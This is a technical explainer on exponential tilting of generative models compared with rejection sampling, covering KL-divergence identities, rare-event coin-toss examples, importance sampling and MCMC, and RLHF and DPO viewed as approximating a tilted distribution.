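# Exponential tilting of a generative model toward a criterion, compared with rejection sampling

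## Tilting, rejection sampling and what beta does

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer can sample from. Its outputs may be sentences, images, molecules or sequences of coin tosses. Users often want outputs that meet some criterion, such as an answer that a grader would mark correct or a chemically stable molecule, and the model may produce these only rarely. Exponential tilting and rejection sampling are two long-established ways to get more of them.

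Tilting needs a reference model p, which is the generative model one starts from and wants to stay close to, and a score f, which gives each output x a number for how well it meets the criterion. It multiplies the probability of every output by exp(beta f(x)) and rescales the result:

q(x) = p(x) exp(beta f(x)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(beta f)]

E_p is the average under p, q is the tilted distribution, and the number beta sets the strength of the tilt. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities under q sum to one. Actuaries call the formula the Esscher transform, and physicists call q a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning to language model fine-tuning, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

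Rejection sampling is blunter. One draws from p, inspects the result, and throws it away unless it passes some test.

A tilted distribution describes what one would like to sample but doesn't provide a way to draw the samples. Rejection sampling is a procedure for drawing samples, including from tilted distributions. Much of the confusion about which is "better" comes from comparing a target distribution with a method of sampling from it.

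### Why the weights are exponential

The case for tilting rests on a particular measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q||p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives any probability to outputs that p never produces, so this framework cannot create such outputs. For example, if q is p restricted to a set of outputs with total probability 1/1000 under p, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

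Now let r be any candidate to replace p. A high average score counts in its favour and distance from p counts against it, with a penalty weight of 1/beta:

J(r) = E_r[f] - (1/beta) KL(r||p)

The tilt q is the unique distribution that maximises J. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove this with a few lines of algebra and no calculus. The proof begins by writing f(x) as (1/beta) log exp(beta f(x)), which lets the score and the penalty share one logarithm:

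J(r) = (1/beta) E_r[log(p(x) exp(beta f(x)) / r(x))]

By the definition of the tilt, p(x) exp(beta f(x)) equals Z q(x). Substituting that and pulling the constant out of the average gives

J(r) = (1/beta) log Z - (1/beta) KL(r||q)

The candidate r appears only in the second term, which is never positive and is zero only when r = q. So q is the optimum, and the maximum value of J is (1/beta) log Z. Any other distribution r falls short of this maximum by exactly KL(r||q)/beta. A training method that maximises J over a restricted set of distributions therefore minimises KL(r||q) over that set.

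A user may not care about J and may simply want a certain average score with as little disturbance to p as possible. The answer is the same q. Setting the two expressions for J(r) equal and rearranging gives

KL(r||q) = KL(r||p) - beta E_r[f] + log Z

Putting r = q makes the left side zero, which yields KL(q||p) = beta E_q[f] - log Z. Subtracting the two lines, for any r,

KL(r||p) = KL(q||p) + KL(r||q) + beta (E_r[f] - E_q[f])

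If r has the same average score as q, the last term is zero, and r is farther from p than q is by exactly KL(r||q). If r has a higher average score, the last term adds to its distance. So no distribution with an average score at least as high as q's has a lower KL divergence from p. Dymetman obtains the equal-score result from the same kind of identity, again without Lagrange multipliers.

The tilt is optimal when closeness is measured by KL divergence. The exponential appears because KL contains a logarithm, and a different penalty leads to a different reweighting. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies a chi-squared penalty, whose optimum multiplies p by a linear function of the score, cut off at zero. An objection to how heavily the exponential favours extreme scores is therefore an objection to KL as the measure of closeness, and the algebra above does not justify that choice.

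All of this assumes that Z is finite. It always is when there are finitely many outputs, and also when the score has an upper limit f_max, because Z is then at most exp(beta f_max). With unbounded scores it depends on how quickly high scores thin out under p. If p is a standard normal distribution and the score is x, Z is finite for every beta. If the score is x squared, Z is finite only for beta below one half, and beyond that point no tilted distribution exists. (The same failure can threaten a model tuned against a faulty judge.)

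Even when Z is finite, we can't compute it exactly for a language model, because it is an average over every output the model could produce and there are too many to enumerate. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) starts from the resulting difficulty that one cannot sample the tilt directly and has to approximate it from draws of p and their scores.

### Reading beta

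The most concrete way to read beta is to compare two outputs, a and b. Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + beta (f(a) - f(b))

Each extra point of score multiplies an output's relative probability by e to the power beta. At beta = 1 that factor is about 2.7, and at beta = 5 it is about 148. Two outputs with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under p, whatever beta is.

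Adding a constant to every score does not change the tilted distribution, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling beta. A value of beta therefore means little without knowing the scale of f. Many papers on language models use beta for the penalty weight, which is the reciprocal of the beta in these formulas, so a small beta in those papers means a strong tilt.

How fast does the average score rise? Differentiating log Z with respect to beta gives E_q[f], and differentiating once more gives the variance of the score under q:

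d E_q[f] / d beta = Var_q(f)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states as a standard result that, for any bounded score, the average score under q never falls as beta grows. The average rises quickly while q still produces a mix of good and bad outputs, and barely changes once nearly all its outputs have the same score.

As already derived, KL(q||p) = beta E_q[f] - log Z, and its derivative with respect to beta is beta Var_q(f). The average score E_q[f] has derivative Var_q(f), so at strength beta a small gain in average score raises the divergence by beta nats per unit of score. The first gains add almost no divergence, because near beta = 0 the average score rises by about beta times the variance of f under p, while the divergence grows only with the square of beta.

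For example, if p is standard normal and the score is x itself, the tilted distribution is normal with mean beta and the same variance. Its divergence from p is beta squared over two, so raising the average score from 0 to 1 adds half a nat of divergence, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds two and a half.

At beta = 0 the weights all equal one and q is just p. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, where beta goes to infinity, as plain reward maximisation among the outputs that p can produce. When many outputs tie for the top score, maximising reward with no KL penalty allows any distribution over them, including one that always returns the same output. As beta grows, however, q approaches p restricted to the top-scoring outputs, with their relative probabilities intact, and its divergence from p approaches minus the log of the total probability p gives them.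 Dymetman stresses that the order of operations matters, because a penalty that shrinks toward zero still breaks the tie, while having no penalty leaves it unresolved. If the score has no maximum, as when the score is x and p is a normal distribution, q keeps moving outward as beta grows.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In Monte Carlo statistics, rejection sampling produces exact samples from a target distribution by accepting or rejecting draws from another distribution, called the proposal. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the textbook version, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1951. It requires a constant M at least as large as the ratio of target to proposal at every output. One draws x from the proposal and accepts it with probability target(x)/(M proposal(x)).

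Suppose the target is the tilt and the proposal is p. The ratio q/p is exp(beta f)/Z, its largest value is exp(beta f_max)/Z, and Z drops out of the acceptance probability:

accept x with probability exp(beta (f(x) - f_max))

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) record this as a folklore result in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. The probability of drawing x and then accepting it is p(x) exp(beta f(x)) exp(-beta f_max), which is proportional to q(x). Summing over all outputs gives the acceptance rate, Z exp(-beta f_max), and dividing the first probability by this rate gives exactly q(x).

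So anyone who can draw from p, compute f and bound f from above can sample the tilt exactly without knowing Z. If the bound is too high by d, the samples are still exact, but the procedure needs exp(beta d) times as many draws. If the bound is too low, the best outputs, those with f above the bound, would need acceptance probabilities greater than one, so the accepted sample contains too few of them.

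Exact rejection sampling takes exp(beta f_max)/Z draws per accepted output on average. This is never less than the exponential of KL(q||p), because f_max is at least as large as the average score under q. A tilt 10 nats away from p therefore takes at least 22,000 draws per sample on average, and one 20 nats away takes at least 485 million. For scores between zero and R_max, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives the number of draws as about exp(beta R_max), which is the worst case, where Z is close to one. Under the chi-squared penalty, the weights grow linearly with the score, so the number of draws grows far more slowly.

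*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes strong tilts as computationally infeasible with rejection sampling, even when it is applied one denoising step at a time in a diffusion model. Xiong and colleagues add that the ratio M often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Anil and colleagues note that, in practice, people often give up on the exact tilt and keep a fixed fraction of the draws.

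The other meaning of "rejection sampling" is simpler and probably more common. Let E be the set of outputs that satisfy a yes-or-no criterion. Rejection sampling in this sense draws from p, keeps the outputs in E and discards the rest. It is the same procedure with acceptance probabilities of one and zero. The kept outputs follow the conditional distribution p(x|E), which equals p(x)/p(E) inside E and zero outside, and each one takes 1/p(E) draws on average. People who contrast "tilting" with "rejection sampling" usually mean to contrast q with p(x|E).

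Those two distributions are close relatives. Give every output in E a score of 1 and every other output a score of 0. Then

Z = 1 - p(E) + p(E) exp(beta)

and the share of q that lies in E is q(E) = p(E) exp(beta)/Z. Since all members of E have the same score, tilting leaves their relative probabilities alone, and the same goes for the outputs outside E. At every beta the tilt is therefore a mixture of p(x|E), with weight q(E), and p confined to the failures, with weight 1 - q(E). As beta goes to infinity the failures vanish and p(x|E) remains. Plain filtering is the infinite-beta limit of tilting with a yes-or-no score.

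Dymetman works out this limit in detail. Of all the distributions that put all their probability on E, p(x|E) has the smallest KL divergence from p, which is -log p(E). The total variation distance between the tilt and p(x|E) (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) equals the probability that the tilt still puts outside E, so it shrinks to zero. The behaviour of KL divergence depends on its direction. From p(x|E) to the tilt, it also shrinks to zero, but from the tilt to p(x|E), it is infinite at every finite beta, because the tilt always leaves some probability on outputs that p(x|E) forbids. A language model normally gives some probability to every string, so the divergence from the model to p(x|E) is also infinite, however good the model is, and training can't minimise it.

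With a graded score and a cut-off, the two targets differ more. If p is the standard normal distribution and the filter keeps only draws with x of 3 or more, about one draw in 740 survives. The survivors average 3.28, and their distribution is 6.6 nats from p. The tilt with the same average is only 5.4 nats from p, because it is the closest distribution to p with that average. But 39% of its probability lies below 3, so being closer to p doesn't help a user for whom 3 is a hard safety limit. Rejection sampling from p can produce the filtered distribution but not this tilt, because the score x has no maximum.

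Many language-model papers use "rejection sampling" in a third sense. As Xiong and colleagues point out, they mean best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In general, best-of-n samples from neither the tilted distribution nor p(x|E).

### A one-in-a-million event

Suppose p produces an output in E once in a million draws, and the score is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. The formulas above give every quantity exactly.

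| beta | Share of q in E | KL divergence from p (nats) | Draws from p per accepted output | Draws from p per accepted output in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 | about 22,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 13.8 | 50% | 6.2 | about 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 13.8 | about 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| infinite (pure E) | 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A beta of 10 makes each member of E 22,000 times likelier relative to everything else, but E still has only about 2% of the probability because it started with one millionth. Its share then rises quickly. Adding a given amount to beta adds the same amount to the log of the odds of E, so the share passes 50% when beta reaches log(1,000,000), which is 13.8, and reaches 99.8% when beta is 20. The divergence increases by about 6 nats as the share goes from 2% to 50%, and by a further 7.6 nats as it goes from 50% to 99.8%. It then levels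 off at 13.8 nats because E already has almost all the probability.

Sampling a tilted target by rejection does not reduce the number of draws needed to find a member of E. In the example, the 50% tilt takes about 500,000 draws from p per accepted output, compared with 1,000,000 for pure E, but half of the accepted outputs are failures. Every member of E has the top score, so the procedure accepts all of them, just as the plain filter does. It also accepts each failure with probability exp(-beta), which is one in a million at this setting. Each output in E therefore takes a million draws on average, whatever the value of beta.

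The example also shows why a beta that suits one model can be useless for another. To put a share s of the tilted distribution on E, one needs

beta = log(s/(1 - s)) + log((1 - p(E))/p(E))

For a target of 90%, Dymetman computes a beta of about 4.4 when p satisfies the criterion 10% of the time, 2.2 when it does so half the time, zero when it already does so 90% of the time, and 16.0 for the one-in-a-million event. Dymetman concludes that the target share is easier to interpret than beta, which seems right, though p(E) may need estimating first. A batch of samples is enough to do this for common events, but for an event this rare the estimate alone takes millions of draws.

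### Other routes to the tilted distribution

Importance sampling keeps every draw and weights it by the target probability divided by the proposal probability. With p as the proposal and the tilt as the target, the weight is proportional to exp(beta f), and dividing by the sum of the weights means Z isn't needed. This gives weighted averages, so it suits estimation better than generation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that roughly exp(KL(q||p)) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided log(q/p) stays near its average under q. The 50% tilt badly violates that condition. The formula gives 500 draws, but only about one in 2,000 batches of 500 draws from p would include a member of E. A better proposal than p helps a great deal. For rare events in Gaussian noise, the usual proposal is itself a plain tilt, which shifts the noise towards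 the most likely way for the event to happen. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove that even then the relative error at a fixed sample size keeps growing as the noise shrinks, though only as the noise strength to the power -1/4, because the shift ignores how the boundary of the event curves.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces independent draws with a chain of small revisions. The Metropolis–Hastings version proposes a change to the current output and accepts it with a probability that depends only on ratios, so Z cancels again. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) applies this to text by picking a random position and regenerating everything after it, with a sharpened version of the model's own distribution as the target. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a similar chain to sample from p(x|E), where E is the set of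 strings that obey a grammar. When the target is the tilted distribution, p generates the new text and the length is fixed, the chain always accepts a revision that raises the score and accepts one that lowers it with probability exp(beta times the change in score). Under mild conditions the chain converges to its target, but this can take a very long time. A yes-or-no score doesn't guide the chain toward E, because all outputs outside E get the same score.

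Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) suits outputs that a model builds piece by piece. It runs many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a cycle for text in which SMC extends each particle, weights it by how promising it looks, and resamples when a few weights begin to dominate, duplicating strong particles and dropping weak ones. The ideal measure of promise is the average of exp(beta f) over all the ways p might finish the text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats this average as the guide for sampling the tilt one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. With exact values, one could sample q directly and never discard anything. For an empty text, though, the average is Z itself, so in practice one has to estimate it, and bad estimates cause SMC to discard good particles early.

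A trained proposal shifts computation from sampling to training. One trains a second model to produce high-scoring outputs, then applies rejection sampling or importance weights to its draws to correct its errors. Anil and colleagues train on the outputs that survive a rejection step, and Dandapanthula and colleagues run rejection sampling from a model already optimised against a score. The gain can be large. If a proposal puts half its probability on the one-in-a-million event E, in the right proportions, it yields a member of E every two draws on average. The weak point is coverage, which is how well the proposal reaches every region where the target has substantial probability. Reweighting can compensate for regions the proposal visits too rarely, though this takes more draws, but it can't compensate for regions the proposal never visits.

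## A case that can be computed exactly: rare totals in coin tosses

Let the reference model p be 100 tosses of a fair coin. Each output x is a sequence of heads and tails, and E is the set of sequences with at least 80 heads. The probability of E is 5.6 × 10^-10, so filtering takes about 1.8 billion runs per success. At a million runs a second, that is one success every half hour.

If the score is now the number of heads, each head multiplies a sequence's relative probability by e^beta. This is equivalent to replacing the fair coin with one whose odds of heads are e^beta to 1. With beta = log 4, about 1.39, the odds are 4 to 1, so the coin lands heads 80% of the time. A run then averages 80 heads, and 56% of runs reach E.

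The tilted distribution has a KL divergence from p of 0.193 nats per toss, or 19.3 nats over the whole sequence. The conditional distribution p(x|E) has a divergence from p of 21.3 nats, which is the natural log of 1.8 billion.

### Correcting the tilt by rejection

The 80% coin often reaches 80 heads, but its successful runs tend to have more heads than a fair coin's. Successful runs of the fair coin usually only just reach 80 and average 80.31 heads, while those of the 80% coin average 82.84.

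| Heads | Share of successes, fair coin | Share of successes, 80% coin | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75.8% | 17.7% | 1 |
| 81 | 18.7% | 17.5% | 1/4 |
| 82 | 4.3% | 16.2% | 1/16 |
| 83 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 1/64 |
| 84 or more | 0.2% | 34.4% | 1/256 or less |

The method in the last column corrects this. It tosses the 80% coin 100 times, discards the run if it has fewer than 80 heads, and otherwise accepts it with probability 4^-(k-80), where k is the number of heads. The tilt multiplies each sequence's probability by 4^k, up to a constant, and the acceptance step cancels that factor. All sequences in E are then equally likely, as they are under a fair coin, so the accepted runs follow p(x|E) exactly.

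About 13% of tilted runs pass both steps, so each exact draw from p(x|E) takes 7.6 runs on average, compared with 1.8 billion for rejection sampling. The number of runs falls by a factor of 235 million, which equals exp(KL(q||p)) exactly because the average score under q equals the threshold. The same choice of beta also gives the highest acceptance rate. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time reaches E in more than 90% of runs, but it overshoots the threshold so far that only 5% of runs pass the correction, and each exact draw takes about 19 runs.

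To estimate only the probability of E, one can keep every successful tilted run and weight it by p(x)/q(x), which is 2.5^100/4^k. About 500 tilted runs then give a standard error of 10%. Counting successes among fair runs would take about 180 billion runs for the same precision.

### Why the tilt is easy to sample

This tilt is easy to sample because the score is a sum over independent parts. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight splits into one factor per toss, as p does. Each toss can therefore be tilted separately and stays independent of the rest. The normalising constant Z is also a product, with each toss contributing (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so Z = 2.5^100. The same argument holds if the coins have different biases. It fails for a score such as the length of the longest run of heads, which depends on the tosses jointly.

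Exponential tilting was first used in insurance. In 1932 the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher wanted to estimate the chance that a year's claims, a sum of many roughly independent amounts, would exceed some large figure. The normal approximation works well near the centre of a distribution but badly in its tail, so Esscher tilted the claims until the large figure became the centre, approximated there, and then undid the tilt in the formula. David Siegmund brought the idea to simulation in 1976 with a study of sequential tests, which are statistical tests that can stop after any observation. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit Siegmund with a principled way of choosing the tilt and note that much later work grew out of it.

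### Looking at only a few of the tosses

Tilting and conditioning give nearly the same probabilities for a small part of the sequence. Given at least 80 heads in 100 fair tosses, the first toss is heads with probability 80.3%, compared with 80% under the tilt. The first two are both heads with probability 64.3%, compared with 64% under the tilt.

This is an instance of the Gibbs conditioning principle. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives a version for n independent draws from a distribution p, conditioned on their average being at least a, where a is above the mean of p. As n grows, the conditional distribution of any single draw approaches the exponential tilt of p with mean a, and the KL divergence between the two goes to zero. The tilt appears because it has the smallest KL divergence from p among all distributions with mean at least a. The chance that n draws from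 p look like a sample from another distribution r shrinks roughly as exp(-n KL(r||p)), so for large n, samples that look like the tilt account for almost all of the probability of the rare average.

*Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2025) extends the result to independent variables that are not identically distributed, such as tosses of coins with different biases. The variables take whole-number values from zero up, and each distribution must be log-concave, meaning that the square of each probability is at least the product of its two neighbours. The result also requires a technical condition, which is often just that the variance of the total grows without limit. It then holds jointly for any fixed number of the variables. The proof bounds the conditional distribution between a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger tilt, then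 brings the two bounds together. The paper also shows that strengthening the tilt while conditioning on the same threshold tends to make every variable larger, so the overshoot in the table is a general feature of such sums.

The principle covers only a fixed number of tosses, not the whole sequence. With n tosses and a threshold of 80%, close to half of tilted runs miss the threshold however large n is, whereas every run drawn from p(x|E) meets it. Anyone who wants complete sequences therefore still needs the rejection step. The principle can also fail when the variables have tails too heavy for any tilt to exist. Cator and Ferrari point to condensation, in which a single variable may account for the whole excess. In insurance, for example, one enormous claim would cause the bad year while the other claims looked ordinary.

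### When there are two ways to succeed

Suppose E is "at least 80 heads or at most 20". By symmetry its probability doubles, to 1.1 × 10^-9. The 80% coin still lands in E in 56% of runs, so the simulation appears to work. But the coin gives 20 or fewer heads only about once in 10^37 runs. Any simulation that a computer could finish would miss the lower half of E and return 5.6 × 10^-10, half the true value. The error bars wouldn't reflect this error, because they are calculated from the same runs.

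In theory, the estimate is still correct on average, because a run with 20 heads would carry a weight of about 6 × 10^27, enough to offset how rarely such runs appear. But the estimate's true variance is about 10^28 times that of plain counting with a fair coin. Rejection sampling has the same problem in another form. The rule "accept with probability 4^-(k-80)" would require a probability far above one at 20 heads, and applying it anyway would yield only sequences from the upper half.

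*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that frequent hits on E are necessary but not sufficient for a reliable estimate. It also shows that, as the event gets rarer, the estimate divided by the true probability approaches one if and only if the number of draws far exceeds the ratio of p(x|E) to the proposal's probability of x, for typical draws x from p(x|E). With the fair coin as the proposal, that ratio is always 1/p(E), or 1.8 billion in the one-sided case. With the 80% coin, it is at most 7.6 in the one-sided case. In the two-sided case, half the draws from p(x|E) have 20 heads or fewer, and for those draws the 80% coin gives a ratio above 10^36.

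Beh and colleagues also analyse a Gaussian version of the one-sided problem. They match the mean and variance of a Gaussian proposal to those of p(x|E). As the event becomes rarer, the divergence from p(x|E) to the proposal settles at about 0.42 nats, so any growing number of draws is enough. But narrowing the variance thins the proposal's tails, which occasionally produces very large weights. They conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work. A plain tilt avoids these large weights in the one-sided case because its weights are largest at the threshold and shrink with every extra head.

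No value of beta works for the two-sided case, because raising the probability of one tail lowers that of the other. A common way to choose beta is to make the tilted distribution's average score match that of p(x|E). Here that average is 50 heads, so this method gives beta = 0, which is the original fair coin.

Two repairs work:

- Before each run, choose at random between the 80% coin and a 20% coin, and compute weights or acceptance probabilities from the mixture. About 13% of runs again survive the rejection step, now split evenly between the tails.
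- Change the score to the distance from 50 heads. The tilt then favours both tails, but the score is no longer a sum over tosses, so the tosses are no longer independent.

Researchers found the problem in more complicated settings. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) examined tilts that standard theory recommended because they targeted the most likely way for a rare event to happen. In some of their examples the variance increased as the event became rarer, and in others it was infinite. In all of them, the event could happen in more than one way. Their replacement estimators gave explicit weight to the less likely ways. In *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, Chan and Lai (2007) later proved that certain mixtures of tilts are asymptotically optimal.

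Missing a route can barely change the estimate and still leave the variance enormous. If E is "at least 80 heads or at most 15", the lower route contributes only 0.04% of the probability, so missing it has little effect on the answer. The variance is still enormous because a run with 15 heads would carry an even larger weight than one with 20. Infinite or exploding variance in such examples is a good sign that the proposal is missing something, but it doesn't show how large the missing part is.

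### Imitating the tilt with fair tosses

Sometimes only an archive of draws from p is available, such as historical weather or market returns, and the tilted distribution can't be sampled directly, as it can by tossing a biased coin. The remaining way to study the tilted distribution is importance sampling with p as the proposal, which in the coin example gives each run a weight of 4^k.

Exact rejection sampling is impractical here. The top score is 100 heads, so one draw from q takes 1.6^100, or about 2.6 × 10^20, fair runs. Reweighting takes far fewer, about exp(19.3), or 2.3 × 10^8, by the exp(KL) rule.

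That figure is only a rough guide. In 235 million fair runs, the highest total is typically about 78 heads, and only one batch of that size in eight contains a run with 80 or more. Yet 56% of the tilted distribution lies at 80 or above. Chatterjee and Diaconis state the rule as a range, from exp(KL - O(s)) to exp(KL + O(s)), where s is the typical spread of log(q/p) under q. For 100 tosses s is 5.5 nats, so changing the exponent by one s changes the required number of runs by a factor of about 250. Seeing even one run with 84 or more heads, one standard deviation above the tilted mean, takes nearly 800 billion fair runs on average.

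The rule becomes sharper as the sequence gets longer, because KL grows in proportion to the number of tosses N, while s grows only with the square root of N. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the binomial case to argue against the more familiar method, which sets the sample size by the variance of the weights. That method requires about 1.36^N runs, or 2.3 × 10^13 at N = 100, which is cautious but not absurd. At N = 10,000, the KL rule gives roughly exp(1,927) runs and the variance method roughly exp(3,075), and the gap between the exponents is far larger than s, which is 55 nats.

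### How far a fixed sample can be tilted

With an archive of fixed size n, the useful question is how large beta can get before the reweighted sample stops resembling q. Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Exponentially Tilted Distributions*, find that the answer depends on whether the variable has an upper limit. They track the quantity

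M = E_p[exp(2 beta f)] / Z^2

which is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. For the coins at beta = log 4 it is the 2.3 × 10^13 of the variance method. If n grows much faster than M, the reweighted sample becomes accurate. They measure accuracy by the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions.

For a bounded score whose probability thins out smoothly towards its maximum, M grows only as a power of beta. If the score is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, M is about beta/2. The tilted distribution concentrates within about 1/beta of the maximum, so the sample needs many draws in that range. At beta = 1,000, an archive of 50,000 draws has about 50 there. Iyer and colleagues also prove that, for such scores, the result depends on where the top few draws happened to fall when n is comparable to M. They show that when n is much smaller than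 M, nearly all the weight goes to the highest draw, so the sample from q is effectively one data point.

A power of beta can still be very large. If the score is the sum of ten independent uniform variables, M is about (beta/2)^10, or around 10^27 at beta = 1,000.

Unbounded scores are harder. For a standard normal score, KL(q||p) is beta^2/2, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem somewhat more than exp(beta^2/2) draws are enough. At beta = 6 that is about 7 × 10^7, before the allowance for spread. M is exp(beta^2), which is about 8,000 at beta = 3 and 4 × 10^15 at beta = 6. Iyer and colleagues' informal statement that the sample again collapses onto its maximum with far fewer than M draws is therefore too pessimistic for the normal distribution. Both exp(beta^2/2) and M grow faster than any power of beta, so the contrast with bounded scores still holds.

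An exponentially distributed score with mean 1 shows more clearly why M can be misleading. The tilt exists for every beta below 1, but M is infinite from beta = 1/2 upwards. At beta = 1/2 the tilted distribution is only 0.31 nats from p, so a modest sample approximates it fairly well. M is infinite because of occasional very large weights, which slow further improvement.

Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generating DDPM-based samples from tilted distributions* that, for bounded variables and a fixed tilt, no other estimator using the same archive has a better worst case as the sample grows.

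The total of 100 tosses is also bounded, and for the coins M does level off. As beta increases, q concentrates on the single sequence of 100 heads and M approaches 2^100, or about 10^30, which is the average number of fair runs needed to see that sequence once.

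## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

The coin tilt was easy to sample because the score was a sum over separate tosses. A score for an essay or a proof depends on the whole text, so a language model's tokens can't be tilted separately in the same way. Developers instead train a copy of p until its draws resemble draws from q.

The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which gives the reference model p. They then sample pairs of answers from p, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is a network that assigns any answer a number, which is used as the score f. Finally, they train a copy of p to maximize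 its average score minus a KL penalty with weight 1/beta. Each prompt has its own p, q and Z, and the training objective averages over prompts.

This objective is J from the first section. J falls short of its maximum by KL(trained model||q)/beta, where q is the tilt, so maximising J means minimising that divergence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this equivalence to whole sequences of an agent's steps and notes that the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that is hard to sample.

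Reward models are usually trained under the Bradley–Terry rule, which assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with odds of exp(f(a) - f(b)) to 1. The tilt multiplies the probability of a relative to b by those odds raised to the power beta. If nine people in ten prefer a, the factor is 9 at beta = 1 and 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, at beta = 10.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat p as a prior, exp(beta f) as the evidence and q as the posterior. They note that without a penalty, if one sequence has the highest score, the best possible model produces only that sequence, even when the score captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty changes the problem from finding the best sequence to matching a distribution.

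They argue that the method succeeds because it matches the target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning degenerates. A related method minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from q to the trained model. It is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but it gives comparable results. Their framing also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. Under this framing, filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning it are two ways of approximating the same kind of target.

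Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why the average score in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from p. Tilting may partly explain this, because if scores under p are roughly normal, the gain in average score under a tilt is proportional to the square root of the divergence, as in the first section's normal example. This explanation applies to the experiments only if models stay close to tilts of p throughout training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had reached a chosen divergence.

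### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for q and solve it for the score:

f(x) = (1/beta) (log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z)

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers:

f(a) - f(b) = (1/beta) (log(q(a)/p(a)) - log(q(b)/p(b)))

The Bradley–Terry rule needs only this difference. One can therefore put the model being trained, m, in place of q and adjust it until it predicts people's choices. If they preferred a to b, the loss is

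-log sigma((1/beta) (log(m(a)/p(a)) - log(m(b)/p(b))))

where sigma(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons. It needs no sampling from the model and no estimate of Z. The trained model then defines a score, (1/beta) log(m/p), of which it is the exact tilt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley–Terry reward can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt.

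In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO's weakness is that its loss depends only on answers in the data set. Xiong and colleagues point out that convergence to the best model is guaranteed only if the comparisons cover all prompts and responses, which is extremely hard to achieve.

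### What training gains and loses

When good answers are rare, rejection sampling from p needs many draws for every question. Xiong and colleagues give an example with beta = 10 and a gap of one point between a typical answer and the best one, in which about one draw in 22,000 is accepted. Fine-tuning also needs many draws, but only during training. Afterwards each answer takes a single draw, and what the model learned on one prompt can carry over to others.

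Training can also reduce the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. Xiong and colleagues move from p to q through a series of progressively stronger tilts. With 11 steps in the example above, each step accepts about 40% of draws. The 11 rates still multiply to 0.00004, so filtering the same draws 11 times would not reduce the number needed. The reduction depends on training a model at each stage to supply fresh draws near the next target. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model replaced human judges. DPO scored 2.15 when trained on the original comparisons, 2.25 with one-step rejection sampling and 2.59 with the staged version.

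Fine-tuning gives up exactness. Rejection sampling could correct the trained model m by accepting each answer x drawn from it with probability proportional to p(x) exp(beta f(x))/m(x). This ratio is easy to compute for a given answer, but the method needs an upper bound on it over all possible answers. The highest possible score provides a bound when answers are drawn from p, but when they are drawn from m, the ratio is largest for answers that training has wrongly suppressed, which are the least likely to appear in the samples.

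Developers can estimate the training objective J from the model's draws and use it to tell which of two models is closer to q. They can't tell how close either model is, because the maximum of J depends on Z, which they can't compute.

The objective also barely penalises missing answers. If a model produces answers covering half of q's probability in the right proportions and never produces the rest, its divergence from q is log 2, which lowers J by 0.69/beta. At beta = 1,000, that is less than a thousandth of a point.

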